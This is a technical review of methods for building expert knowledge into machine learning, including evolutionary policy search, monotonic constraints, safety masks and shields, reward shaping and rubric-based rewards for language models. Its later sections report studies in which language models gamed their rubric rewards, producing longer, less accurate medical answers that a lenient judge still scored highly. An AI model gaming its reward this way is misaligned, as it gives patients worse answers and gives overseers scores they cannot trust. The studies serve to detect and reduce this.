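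The preference score of nearly 100% can exaggerate RHEA's advantage, because it assumes that governments trust the predictor and choose by cost alone, and it counts a win by a single predicted case as much as a win by thousands. The domination rate has a different weakness. The predictor that scored RHEA's policies had also guided their selection for a hundred generations, while the distilled experts were inexact copies that had not been tuned to it. Evolution from scratch is the fairer comparison, because it used the same predictor and the same number of generations. Its poorer results are good evidence that the submissions helped the search, at least as scored by the predictor.

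They are weaker evidence about domain knowledge itself, because the entrants included data scientists and machine-learning experts as well as epidemiologists and public health specialists. Some of the submitted policies had also been produced by machine learning or evolution.

### Tracing credit to teams

Because evolution records the parents of every policy, the builders can trace each one back to the original submissions. A submission starts with a 100% share of itself. Each child's shares are the average of its parents' shares, so the child of A and B is half A and half B. If that child has a child with C, the result is a quarter A, a quarter B and half C. Averaging these shares over all policies on the final front gives each submission's contribution.

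Cognizant's *Phase 2*, a report on an earlier run that helped the judges assess the teams, averages the shares over every generation instead. It adjusts for teams that submitted more policies by making each of their policies less likely to reproduce. The results table lists 22 teams, so most of the 102 entrants apparently contributed no policy to the pool. The leading team's share was 21.4%, the top three teams' combined share was 49%, and the bottom eight's was about 1%. The shares varied little across ten runs.

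Better submissions generally contributed more to RHEA's final front, but Meyerson and colleagues found that some teams with unimpressive scores contributed far more than expected. This can happen when a plan works better in a different context, as in the invented problem, where the second specialist's plan is worth little where it was proposed but valuable in context 1. An organiser who kept only the top-scoring submissions would lose such contributions.

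However, the shares measure descent, and a policy can descend from a submission without keeping anything useful from it. A child might inherit its best weights from one parent and poor ones from the other, yet each parent would get half the credit. Rerunning the search without one team's policies would test more directly what that team added.

### How far to trust the pandemic result

Every score came from one predictor of COVID-19 cases. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, describe an early version, which estimates the epidemic's daily growth as

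growth = (1 − g) × h,

where h is the growth expected from recent cases and g, between 0 and 1, is the effect of the measures in force. A hard constraint ensures that making a measure stricter never lowers g. In a 14-day test on 20 countries in May 2020, the predicted number of new cases was off by an average of 42% of the true number. This was better than the four standard methods they tried, and they called the whole system a proof of concept. The competition needed a later version that covered 12 interventions instead of eight, and its plans ran for 90 days, which gave errors more time to build up.

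Evolution can exploit such errors, because a policy that benefits from a flaw in the predictor scores as well as one that would really reduce infections. This matters most for RHEA's more unusual ideas. Some of its plans changed measures more often than the experts' plans did, or repeated them in a stronger weekly cycle. Weekly cycles are feasible, since Portugal and France used them for a time. But RHEA scored a plan's burden only by how strict its measures were, so the search could change the rules every few days with no penalty for the confusion.

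Each measure also had the same cost everywhere. Closing all schools and confining people to their homes with minimal exceptions each cost 3 units a day, while closing the borders cost 4. Few governments would agree with those costs, and Meyerson and colleagues advise working out local ones before using the method. They also had not tested RHEA's policies with decision-makers. *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19* describes how one of the competition's winning teams worked with the government of Valencia in Spain, but that collaboration tested the team's own models.

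Meyerson and colleagues also name conditions under which RHEA wouldn't help. If the problem is easy, a search can solve it without experts. If it is hard but no useful and diverse experts exist, RHEA has nothing worth recombining. The method also fails if experts can't agree on how to define the contexts and actions. MYCIN's builders had a similar problem when their experts thought in different concepts, and it could easily recur in medicine.

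### Later uses of the method

Young, Francon and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, applied RHEA to decisions about farmland and forest, aiming to reduce carbon emissions while changing as little land as possible. They seeded the search with two simple policies, one that changed nothing and one that turned as much land as it could into forest. Without these seeds, ten runs of evolution missed the half of the front with the smallest changes, which includes the most realistic options. With the seeds, the evolved policies beat a strong hand-designed rule overall, although the rule did slightly better when little land was to change.

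Adding 19 more seeds, all copied from that rule at different settings, brought no significant improvement. The policy of changing nothing was an ancestor of 94% of the final front and made up over 30% of its ancestry on average. A search may need only a few seeds, provided they cover the extremes. Because the extra seeds all came from one rule, this experiment doesn't show what 19 people with different ideas would have added.

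Two related projects on chlorinating drinking water, *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (2025) and *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), keep the evolutionary search, but neither method includes a step for gathering expert policies. The 2026 project reduces the problem of a flawed predictor by running the best evolved policies in a detailed simulator of the water network, retraining the predictor on the results and then resuming the search.

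A language model can also combine experts' methods. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this to forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions. The system first wrote its own versions of eight expert teams' methods. A language model then analysed pairs of these methods and described a hybrid of each pair, and the system wrote and repeatedly improved the code. Of 26 hybrids, 11 forecast better than both parents. Ten also beat the official ensemble, which combines the forecasts of dozens of expert teams.

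Because these were prediction models, Aygün and colleagues could score them against actual admissions, which Meyerson and colleagues couldn't do for policies that nobody had carried out. However, the comparison between the hybrids and the ensemble covered only three weekly forecast dates, and so many hybrids were tested that some may have beaten the ensemble by luck.

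## Limits and hints during training

Seeding and evolutionary search both let the learner discard the experts' knowledge. A builder who wants some of that knowledge to hold throughout training can restrict what the model may learn or do. If the expert only has a view about which situations are promising, the builder can add a hint to the reward instead.

### Fixing the direction of an effect

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction in which an input may move the output. If f predicts the chance of survival and x is the stage of a cancer, the constraint is

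f(x′, z) ≤ f(x, z) whenever x′ > x,

where z stands for all the other inputs, which stay the same. The expert supplies only the direction. The data still determine how steeply survival falls and at which stages.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used such constraints to make learned rules acceptable to physicians. Their program learned to screen for early dementia from patients' age, sex, education and answers to two short memory and orientation tests. Its rules were accurate, but some counted wrong answers as signs of health. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

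The program built each rule one condition at a time, which produced backward conditions in two ways. Few patients remained by the end of a long rule, so chance patterns looked informative. Several conditions also often worked about equally well, and the program might pick a backward one over a sensible one. In the constrained version, the user declared a direction for each input, and the program removed any condition that went against that direction before choosing.

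Constraining the rules did not reduce accuracy. Over 50 random splits of the data, the constrained rules were right 90.7% of the time and the unconstrained ones 90.6%. The unconstrained rule lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 were backward. When the group reversed all the directions, accuracy fell to 88.1%.

Two neurologists then rated 16 rule lists of each kind, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how willing they would be to follow them. One, who had worked on the project, gave average ratings of 3.25 without constraints and 5.56 with them. The other, who didn't know the study's purpose, gave averages of 0.25 and 2.38. The same team's later paper, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing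 to use them.

An average of 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal, and one of the constrained lists may show why. Its last rule classed anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, so a professor who failed every question would have passed the screen. Every condition in that list affects the classification in the correct direction. But a monotonic constraint controls only the direction of an effect, not its size, so weak evidence of health can still outweigh strong evidence of illness.

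The constraint also fails when an effect changes direction. Blood potassium is dangerous when it is too low or too high, so neither direction is right over the whole range. Because the constraint was hard, Pazzani and colleagues' program could not learn a backward condition however strong the evidence for it. They planned a softer version that would allow a backward condition if no acceptable condition was informative enough.

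### The prostate cancer study

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, a Stanford team tested monotonic constraints on a modern model and a much larger data set. The records covered 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. The model used 23 inputs to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and about 75% of the patients were.

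The team surveyed five clinicians, asking how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. It took the inputs on which most of them agreed and discussed these with its main clinical collaborator. That left nine inputs that should never raise predicted survival as they increase:

- age and a score for other illnesses
- four measures of the cancer's stage
- the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that tends to rise with the disease
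- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

The team built the model from gradient-boosted trees with XGBoost. To keep each tree monotonic, XGBoost rejects any split that would give the higher stage the better survival. It then keeps the values from later splits on either side from crossing the midpoint between the two branches' values. If no tree's output rises with stage, their sum can't either, so the whole model is monotonic.

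Without constraints, a model trained on 68,345 patients reached an AUC of 0.77, but its predicted survival went up and down as tumour stage, PSA or secondary Gleason pattern increased, even at values that many patients had. The constrained model had none of these reversals and also reached an AUC of 0.77.

The team then repeated the comparison at 18 training sizes between 100 and 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples at each size. The constraints improved performance only at 100 and 200 patients. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2005) had recommended such constraints for small data sets because they leave the learner fewer functions to choose from. Above 200 patients, the two models performed alike but still gave some patients different predictions. Many functions fit these records about equally well, and the constraints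 select one that clinicians would recognise.

Constraints can still do harm. When the team reversed all nine directions, performance was worse at every training size. But a single wrong direction might lower the AUC too little to notice, so the test scores can't replace the survey. The test patients came from the same database and two years as the training patients. If the irregular patterns came from quirks in those records, a constrained model might do better elsewhere, but only external validation could establish that.

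### Whether clinicians preferred the constrained model

The Stanford team also tested whether clinicians could tell which model agreed better with their experience. Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw a bar chart from each model and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. The charts showed the five largest contributions to the prediction, calculated with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The team trained the models on sets of 400 patients and picked the pairs whose SHAP values differed most.

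The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they had no detectable preference. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

The team instead emphasises that the odds of choosing the constrained model rose by about 34% for each unit of difference between the two charts (p = 0.031). They take this as early evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the two differ enough. But clinicians chose the constrained model slightly less than half the time overall, so the trend also implies that they leaned towards the unconstrained model when the charts were similar. Each patient went to only one clinician, so the experiment couldn't measure agreement between clinicians.

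The charts may have been the wrong thing to show. Pazzani and colleagues' neurologists read whole rule lists, where they could see a backward condition directly. A chart for one patient can't show that a later stage would have raised the predicted survival, because seeing this requires two predictions that differ only in stage. A curve of predicted survival against stage would have made the reversal obvious.

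### Masks, shields and budgets

For a policy, the expert's knowledge is often about what nobody should do. A mask is a list C(s) of the actions allowed in each state s. If the policy gives each action a a score z, the masked probabilities are

P(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), summed over the actions b in C(s),

and every other action has a probability of zero. Suppose a policy would wait with probability 0.5, give a low dose of vasopressor with probability 0.3 and a high dose with probability 0.2. If the mask removes waiting, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. In Q-learning, the update must also use the best allowed action in the next state. Otherwise the learner overvalues states because of options it will never have.

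A mask takes effect from the first step of training, which matters in medicine because some learned sepsis policies have recommended unsafe doses. It works only if the measurements are right, the expert has listed the right actions and at least one action is still allowed. It also applies to each step separately, so a series of allowed actions can still lead to a state where every option is bad.

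A shield is designed to prevent this. In a cooling plant, for example, a chiller (a machine that cools water) might have to stay off for two hours after it stops. A mask based on the current water temperature would let the policy switch the chiller off whenever the water was cold enough. A shield would also account for how warm the water could get during those two hours.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to compute shields automatically from a written rule about sequences of events and a simplified model of the environment. In outline, the computation marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the controller can't be sure of avoiding a marked one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that keep the system out of marked states, and can replace any other action the learner picks with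 a safe one.

Because the shield checks only what goes into and comes out of the learner, it works even when the learner is a neural network that nobody can interpret. It also improved learning in most of the paper's experiments. Its main drawback is that someone has to supply the model of when each action is unsafe. That is feasible for a water tank but much harder for a patient, whose response to a drug is often what the learner has to learn.

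Some harms are acceptable in small amounts, and for these the builder can set a budget. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each step a cost c as well as a reward r, and looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. A common method subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts the weight λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)).

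The penalty weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The builder has to guess this weight in an ordinary soft constraint, but a budget lets the expert state a limit in familiar units, such as minutes of low blood pressure per patient.

However, the budget applies to the average across patients. Suppose the limit is 0.1 hours of dangerously low pressure per patient, ignoring the discount. A policy that leaves 99 patients with none and one patient with ten hours meets this limit exactly. The policy may also exceed the budget for much of its training, before λ settles.

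| Device | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | The policy never takes a forbidden action, even early in training | Correct measurements, a correct list and at least one action left |
| Shield | No sequence of events breaks the written rule | A model that covers everything the environment can do |
| Cost budget | The average cost is within the limit once training has succeeded | A cost that captures the real harm, and enough experience to estimate it |

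### Eighty-three constraints on a cooling plant

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) combined guaranteed and predicted limits in two working plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and flow rates, to use as little energy as possible. The researchers, mostly from DeepMind and Google, worked with the plants' managers and the building-controls company Trane to write 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings.

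The program first generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 constraints on actions. A group of neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and the most extreme value that each constrained reading would reach. For an upper limit u, the program dropped a combination if

μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F and α is 1. A combination with a predicted peak of 44.0 ± 0.5 would stay, but one with 44.6 ± 0.8 would go, even though its expected peak is within the limit. From what remained, the program usually chose the lowest energy use on a similarly cautious estimate, and occasionally tried something else in order to learn.

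The 59 constraints on settings were therefore certain to hold, while the other 24 held only as far as the predictions were right. Luo and colleagues had considered the two usual alternatives for the sensor readings, soft constraints and hard limits. Soft constraints needed specific penalty values, which they found very hard to get from people, and no controller could guarantee a hard limit on future readings.

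The program and the existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The program used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did. Trane had tuned that controller before the trial, so the gain over an ordinary plant might be larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the result as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a lasting, broad rollout.

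Most of the trouble came from the constraints. Sometimes constraints that were reasonable individually ruled out every possible setting when combined. At other times, they stopped the program from doing things that the old controller did and that the program would also have chosen. In each case, the team had to work out with Trane which constraints to relax. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list all their requirements in advance. MYCIN's builders had the same difficulty when they interviewed physicians.

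The plant's chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used hand-written rules, based on expert advice and past data, to set the number of running chillers.

In the past data, the old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks learned to ignore them when predicting energy use. Ordinary prediction error didn't reveal this, but the team found it by checking the networks against a few dozen relationships that experts expected, such as that running two chillers at low demand uses more energy than running one. The team then used a combined score on these checks as the main basis for deciding whether to put a new model into service.

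The trials were too short to test the system with and without each component, so nobody knows how much a given constraint added to energy use or how much trouble it prevented.

### Rewards that guide without changing the goal

An expert may have a good idea of which situations are promising without being able to list forbidden actions. Reward shaping turns that judgment into an extra reward at each step, so the learner gets feedback before the final outcome. The risk is that it learns to maximize the extra reward instead of achieving the intended outcome.

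In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a bicycle simulator in which they rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus avoids this problem. The expert gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. When the learner moves from s to s′, the bonus is

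F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much as the learner gained. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the process never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero because γ is below 1, which gives the same total. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

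Suppose a patient starts with low blood pressure, can become stable and can then be discharged from intensive care, which earns a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for low pressure, 5 for stable and 0 after discharge. One policy stabilises the patient and then discharges them. A second policy stabilises the patient, lets the pressure fall again and repeats this forever. The table compares the two policies' values with no bonus, with a simple bonus of 5 each time the pressure recovers, and with the potential-based bonus.

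| Bonus | Stabilise and discharge | Endless relapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| 5 for each recovery | 14 | 26.3 |
| Potential-based | 7 | −2 |

Under the simple bonus, the best policy is to make the patient relapse as often as possible. The potential-based bonus lowers both values by 2, so the gap between them is still 9.

A good potential can greatly speed up learning. If Φ(s) equalled the value of the best policy from s, the expected reward plus bonus would be zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The learner could then judge an action after one step instead of waiting days for an outcome. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, in Q-learning and similar methods, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's starting estimates. It is therefore a form of seeding, which enough data will override.

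The proof applies only to the best policy, which a learner may not have reached when training stops. A misleading potential can send the learner in the wrong direction for a long time. The proof also fails if final states have different potentials. If discharge had a potential of 5 and death had 0, the leftover term would favour discharge by more than the real reward does, which changes the goal. When the proof holds, potential-based shaping leaves the goal unchanged, so it can't repair a reward that omits something, such as a drug's side effects. Those have to go into the reward itself or into a constraint.

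### When the expert is unsure of the constraint

Experts often believe that a restriction would help without knowing its exact form. Someone who designs film recommendations may be confident that variety matters but unsure whether it means three genres in the last five films or two in the last ten. In *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021) let the expert propose several versions, and the system selects among them based on results.

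Their method trains one learner for each restriction and usually includes one with no restriction. Each restriction is a mask, so its learner considers only the actions it allows. Before each episode, the program picks the learner with the highest value of

average past return + c × √(log h / n),

where h is the number of episodes so far, n is the number of times this learner has been in charge, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that after 100 episodes one learner has averaged 0.7 over 60 turns and another has averaged 0.6 over 10 turns. With c = 1, their scores are 0.98 and 1.28, so the program tries the second learner again, because its average is still uncertain. The program also shares what happens in each episode with the other learners, as far as their restrictions allow.

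This formula can keep poor learners in use for a long time, so the method also eliminates some of them. It drops a learner when three conditions hold:

- its value estimates have barely changed over its last 20 turns
- another learner has a higher average return
- a less restricted learner that allows everything it allows is still in use.

Because of the last condition, dropping a learner by mistake never makes a good policy unreachable. In one test, Mu and colleagues counted a learner as settled while its estimates were still changing by up to five times the original limit. The program then eliminated learners sooner, and performance improved.

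They compared the method with an ordinary unrestricted learner and with an earlier selection method that never eliminates anything. The figures below are the number of episodes each alternative needed to reach 90% of the best return, divided by the number the method needed.

| Simulated task | Restrictions tried | Selection without elimination | Unrestricted learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing algebra problems for students | 13 | 3.0 | More than 20 |
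| Recommending films | 12 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| HIV treatment | 7 | 27 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

The gain over unrestricted learning was largest in the algebra task, where the learner had 51 problems to choose from. Restrictions help more when there are many actions to explore. However, committing to one restriction in advance would have been risky, because the tightest one led to fast learning but a much lower final return in the same task.

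Although every restriction in the HIV task excluded the best policy, the method still needed fewer episodes than the unrestricted learner. The restrictions probably produced reasonable early decisions that the other learners could also learn from. Without elimination, the program kept returning to the poor restrictions, which explains the factor of 27.

All of these results come from simulators, and few of the restrictions came from experts. The HIV restrictions were policies that had worked for other simulated patient groups, and the algebra restrictions were automatically generated maps of which skills come first. The experiments therefore show that the method can sort good restrictions from bad ones, but not how good a clinician's suggestions would be.

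Mu and colleagues also distinguish their restrictions from safety constraints. The program identifies a bad restriction by acting on it for a while, and the unrestricted learner can try any action. A limit that protects patients would have to apply to that learner too.

### Experts who approve or change actions

Experts who can't write down all their constraints can instead judge proposals one at a time. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a regional health budget in Thailand among nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour and accident prevention. Experts review each proposal, and if they don't approve it, the system uses their modified version. During training, they rejected or modified 8.2% of the candidate policies.

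Two automatic checks preceded expert review. One limited how far each update could change the policy, and the other required a policy to beat existing practice even under pessimistic assumptions about how people would respond. Training also penalised large shifts in the budget from one quarter to the next. This penalty isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. It was meant to do so because health offices can't reorganise every three months.

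In simulation, the chosen policy prevented the loss of 34.1% more years of healthy life than past budgets, and 15.7% more than a plan by a committee of 15 specialists. Without the three safety layers, the simulated benefit was 2.3% higher, but the search produced 47 policies that reviewers considered harmful, infeasible or unethical. Only the experts caught the six that relied on missing infrastructure and the six that were politically impossible. The simulator couldn't represent either problem, so further training wouldn't have removed them.

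These comparisons used real reviewers but simulated outcomes. A 12-month pilot in Yasothon province provides some real-world evidence. The province's composite health score improved by 23.1 points relative to neighbouring Roi Et, which kept its existing policies. However, the pilot compared only two provinces, so other local changes could have produced part of the difference, and Roi Et is outside the five-province health region for which the group built the system. Local officials also adapted the recommendations, and no province used them without expert review, so the pilot can't separate the experts' contribution from the system's.

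In a smaller study, *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, physicians made the final dosing decisions for real patients. A system called CURATE.AI recommended a dose at each monthly visit, for up to four visits, and the researchers recorded whether the physician agreed. The pilot tested whether this arrangement was feasible, not whether it improved patients' health. The recorded disagreements could help a builder find missing constraints, but only if the physicians also explained why they chose a different dose.

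## Expert knowledge written in ordinary language

Most of the methods described so far need someone to put the expert's knowledge into a form a program can use, such as a decision tree or a list of allowed actions. Language models can now do much of this work. An expert can describe a strategy, list what a good answer should contain or explain what was wrong with a decision, and a language model turns the words into something a learner can train on. The main risk is that the language model misstates what the expert said or adds assumptions the expert didn't make, and an expert who can't read the resulting code may not notice.

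### From advice to a policy

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, used the language model GPT-4o to turn written advice into the structure of a policy. The advice describes the strategy, the inputs and the available actions. GPT-4o then works in four steps:

1. It lists the inputs and the intermediate quantities that the advice implies, such as a target angle for a spacecraft.
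2. It puts these in the order in which the policy must compute them, and names what each one depends on.
3. It marks each connection as positive or negative and gives it a rough starting weight, such as −0.1 for a negative one.
4. It writes the policy as program code with adjustable weights.

Imitation then fits the weights to a few recorded demonstrations.

For a car-racing game, the advice included an instruction to steer less at higher speeds, with almost no steering as speed approached 1 on the policy's scale. GPT-4o wrote

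steering = w × (target heading − current heading) × (1 − speed).

Training sets the weight w but can't remove the factor (1 − speed), so the translated advice is partly a seed and partly a hard constraint. Training on the demonstrations can correct a poor starting weight, but it can't add a missing input or fix a wrong connection.

The table shows the results in car racing and the lunar lander game after ten demonstrations.

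| Policy | Lunar lander, successful landings | Car racing, reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's structure | 89% | 922 |
| A researcher's structure, from the same advice | 88% | 922 |
| GPT-4o's structure, random starting weights | 70% | 824 |
| The demonstrator | 89% | 913 |

GPT-4o's translation worked as well as the researcher's on average, although its lunar lander results varied about twice as much between sets of demonstrations. Random starting weights did much worse, as in Towell and Shavlik's experiments. The lunar lander policy had only 15 adjustable numbers, yet it landed more often than an ordinary network with 25 times as many. In car racing, the translated policy kept about 65% of its reward when the researchers added considerable random noise to its controls, while the ordinary network's reward fell much further.

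The advice in these tests was probably more complete than a busy specialist would provide. The lunar lander demonstrations came from a ready-made program, and the researchers wrote the advice by describing how that program worked. In car racing, a researcher who had practised extensively supplied both the advice and the demonstrations.

### Advice from people who leave things out

Zhu's (2026) Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, tested shorter advice in the racing game. None of the 34 participants was a domain expert, and 29 had little or no experience developing AI. Half taught the car only by driving it, and their demonstrations trained an ordinary network. The other half could also type instructions, watch the resulting policy drive and revise their instructions.

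The instructions were brief, averaging 55 tokens (short pieces of text) per person. One participant wrote only "Stay within the grey track". The language model had to fill the gaps from general knowledge, guided by an example from the lunar lander game.

The two groups' policies drove at about the same speed on the track used for teaching, but the group that gave instructions used 44% less demonstration data. On unfamiliar tracks, its policies averaged about 8 units faster than the other group's, where typical speeds on the teaching track were around 50.

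Because the groups differed in both the instructions and the type of model, Zhu also tested a structure that the language model generated without instructions. This structure did worse in every condition, so the participants' few sentences added something it lacked. Driving is an easy case, though, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. In a specialised field, the model may fill gaps in the expert's instructions with worse assumptions, and the expert may not think to check what they were.

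### Turning a rubric into a reward

Some expert knowledge is about judging results rather than producing them. A physician may find it easier to grade a written answer to a patient than to specify how a language model should write one. A rubric lists the criteria for such grading. The best-known medical collection of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models. It has 5,000 health conversations, with criteria that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025).

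Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. The model being trained writes 16 answers to each question, and a second language model, the judge, checks them against the rubric. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In its usual form, the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights),

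with any result below 0 counted as 0.

One of their rubrics concerns a man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) who needs sodium bicarbonate. A standard formula puts his total deficit at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours because correcting acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Suppose one answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why, while another discusses the patient's results at length, notes that he needs cautious treatment and then recommends all 780 mEq.

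| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Yes | No |
| Works out the 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | No | Yes |
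| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 9/22 = 0.41 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

The two answers earn the same reward, although one could harm the patient. If the judge also credits the unsafe answer for working out the 780 mEq and misses its failure to note the lower dose, the unsafe answer's reward rises to 12/22, or 0.55. For their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with standard values for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls. With these values, a careful judge would give the safe answer 0.49 and the unsafe one 0.38, but the lenient judge would still score the unsafe answer higher, at 0.51 to 0.49.

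### What rubrics improved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In this comparison, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
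| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but the physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model derived from reference answers. Expert knowledge still seems to have mattered, since rubrics written without a reference answer did worse. Apparently, either a good answer or a list of criteria could convey that knowledge.

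Physicians' time is expensive, so later projects tried to use less of it. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces separate rubrics for each question with general, reusable ones, and reports results competitive with those from human-written rubrics at a much lower cost. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians edited rubrics that a language model had drafted. The edited rubrics produced better models than the drafts, which *ClinAlign* attributes to physicians removing ambiguous and wrongly specified criteria.

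These gains are hard to interpret, because a model can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and testing. A model that learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would therefore have scored well on the test too.

### How models gamed the rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models against either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, and had three leading language models mark the answers again. For medical questions, they found that all three markers rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous check, rising from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common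 error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example.

Training the medical model with a stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. The three markers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

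Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content was partly responsible. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. Language models wrote these rubrics, but HealthBench's physician-written criteria also favor inclusion, which carries about 76% of their weight. It is easier for an expert to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could go wrong.

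*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage in medicine to adding up scores for separate criteria. Each criterion is worth a fixed score, so a model can make up for a missed decision with easy extras, such as a reminder to drink fluids. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required a referral that wasn't buried in text.

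The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, the 150 mEq dose, its explanation and the warning about the full dose could form one group with a total weight of 10, and the other four criteria could form a second with a weight of 13. The safe answer would then score 10/23, or 0.43, and the unsafe one would score 0 because it fails a criterion in each group. The lenient judge would still pass the unsafe answer on every criterion in the second group, for a reward of 0.57, so grouping still requires a good judge.

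In the experiments, coverage was the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
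| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. Even the best grouped version remained well below the original model. Training the model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as the best grouped rubric. But it lowered the model's score on a medical multiple-choice test by almost six points. A builder with good example answers should at least compare the two methods before choosing rubric rewards.

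### Critiques of an agent's actions

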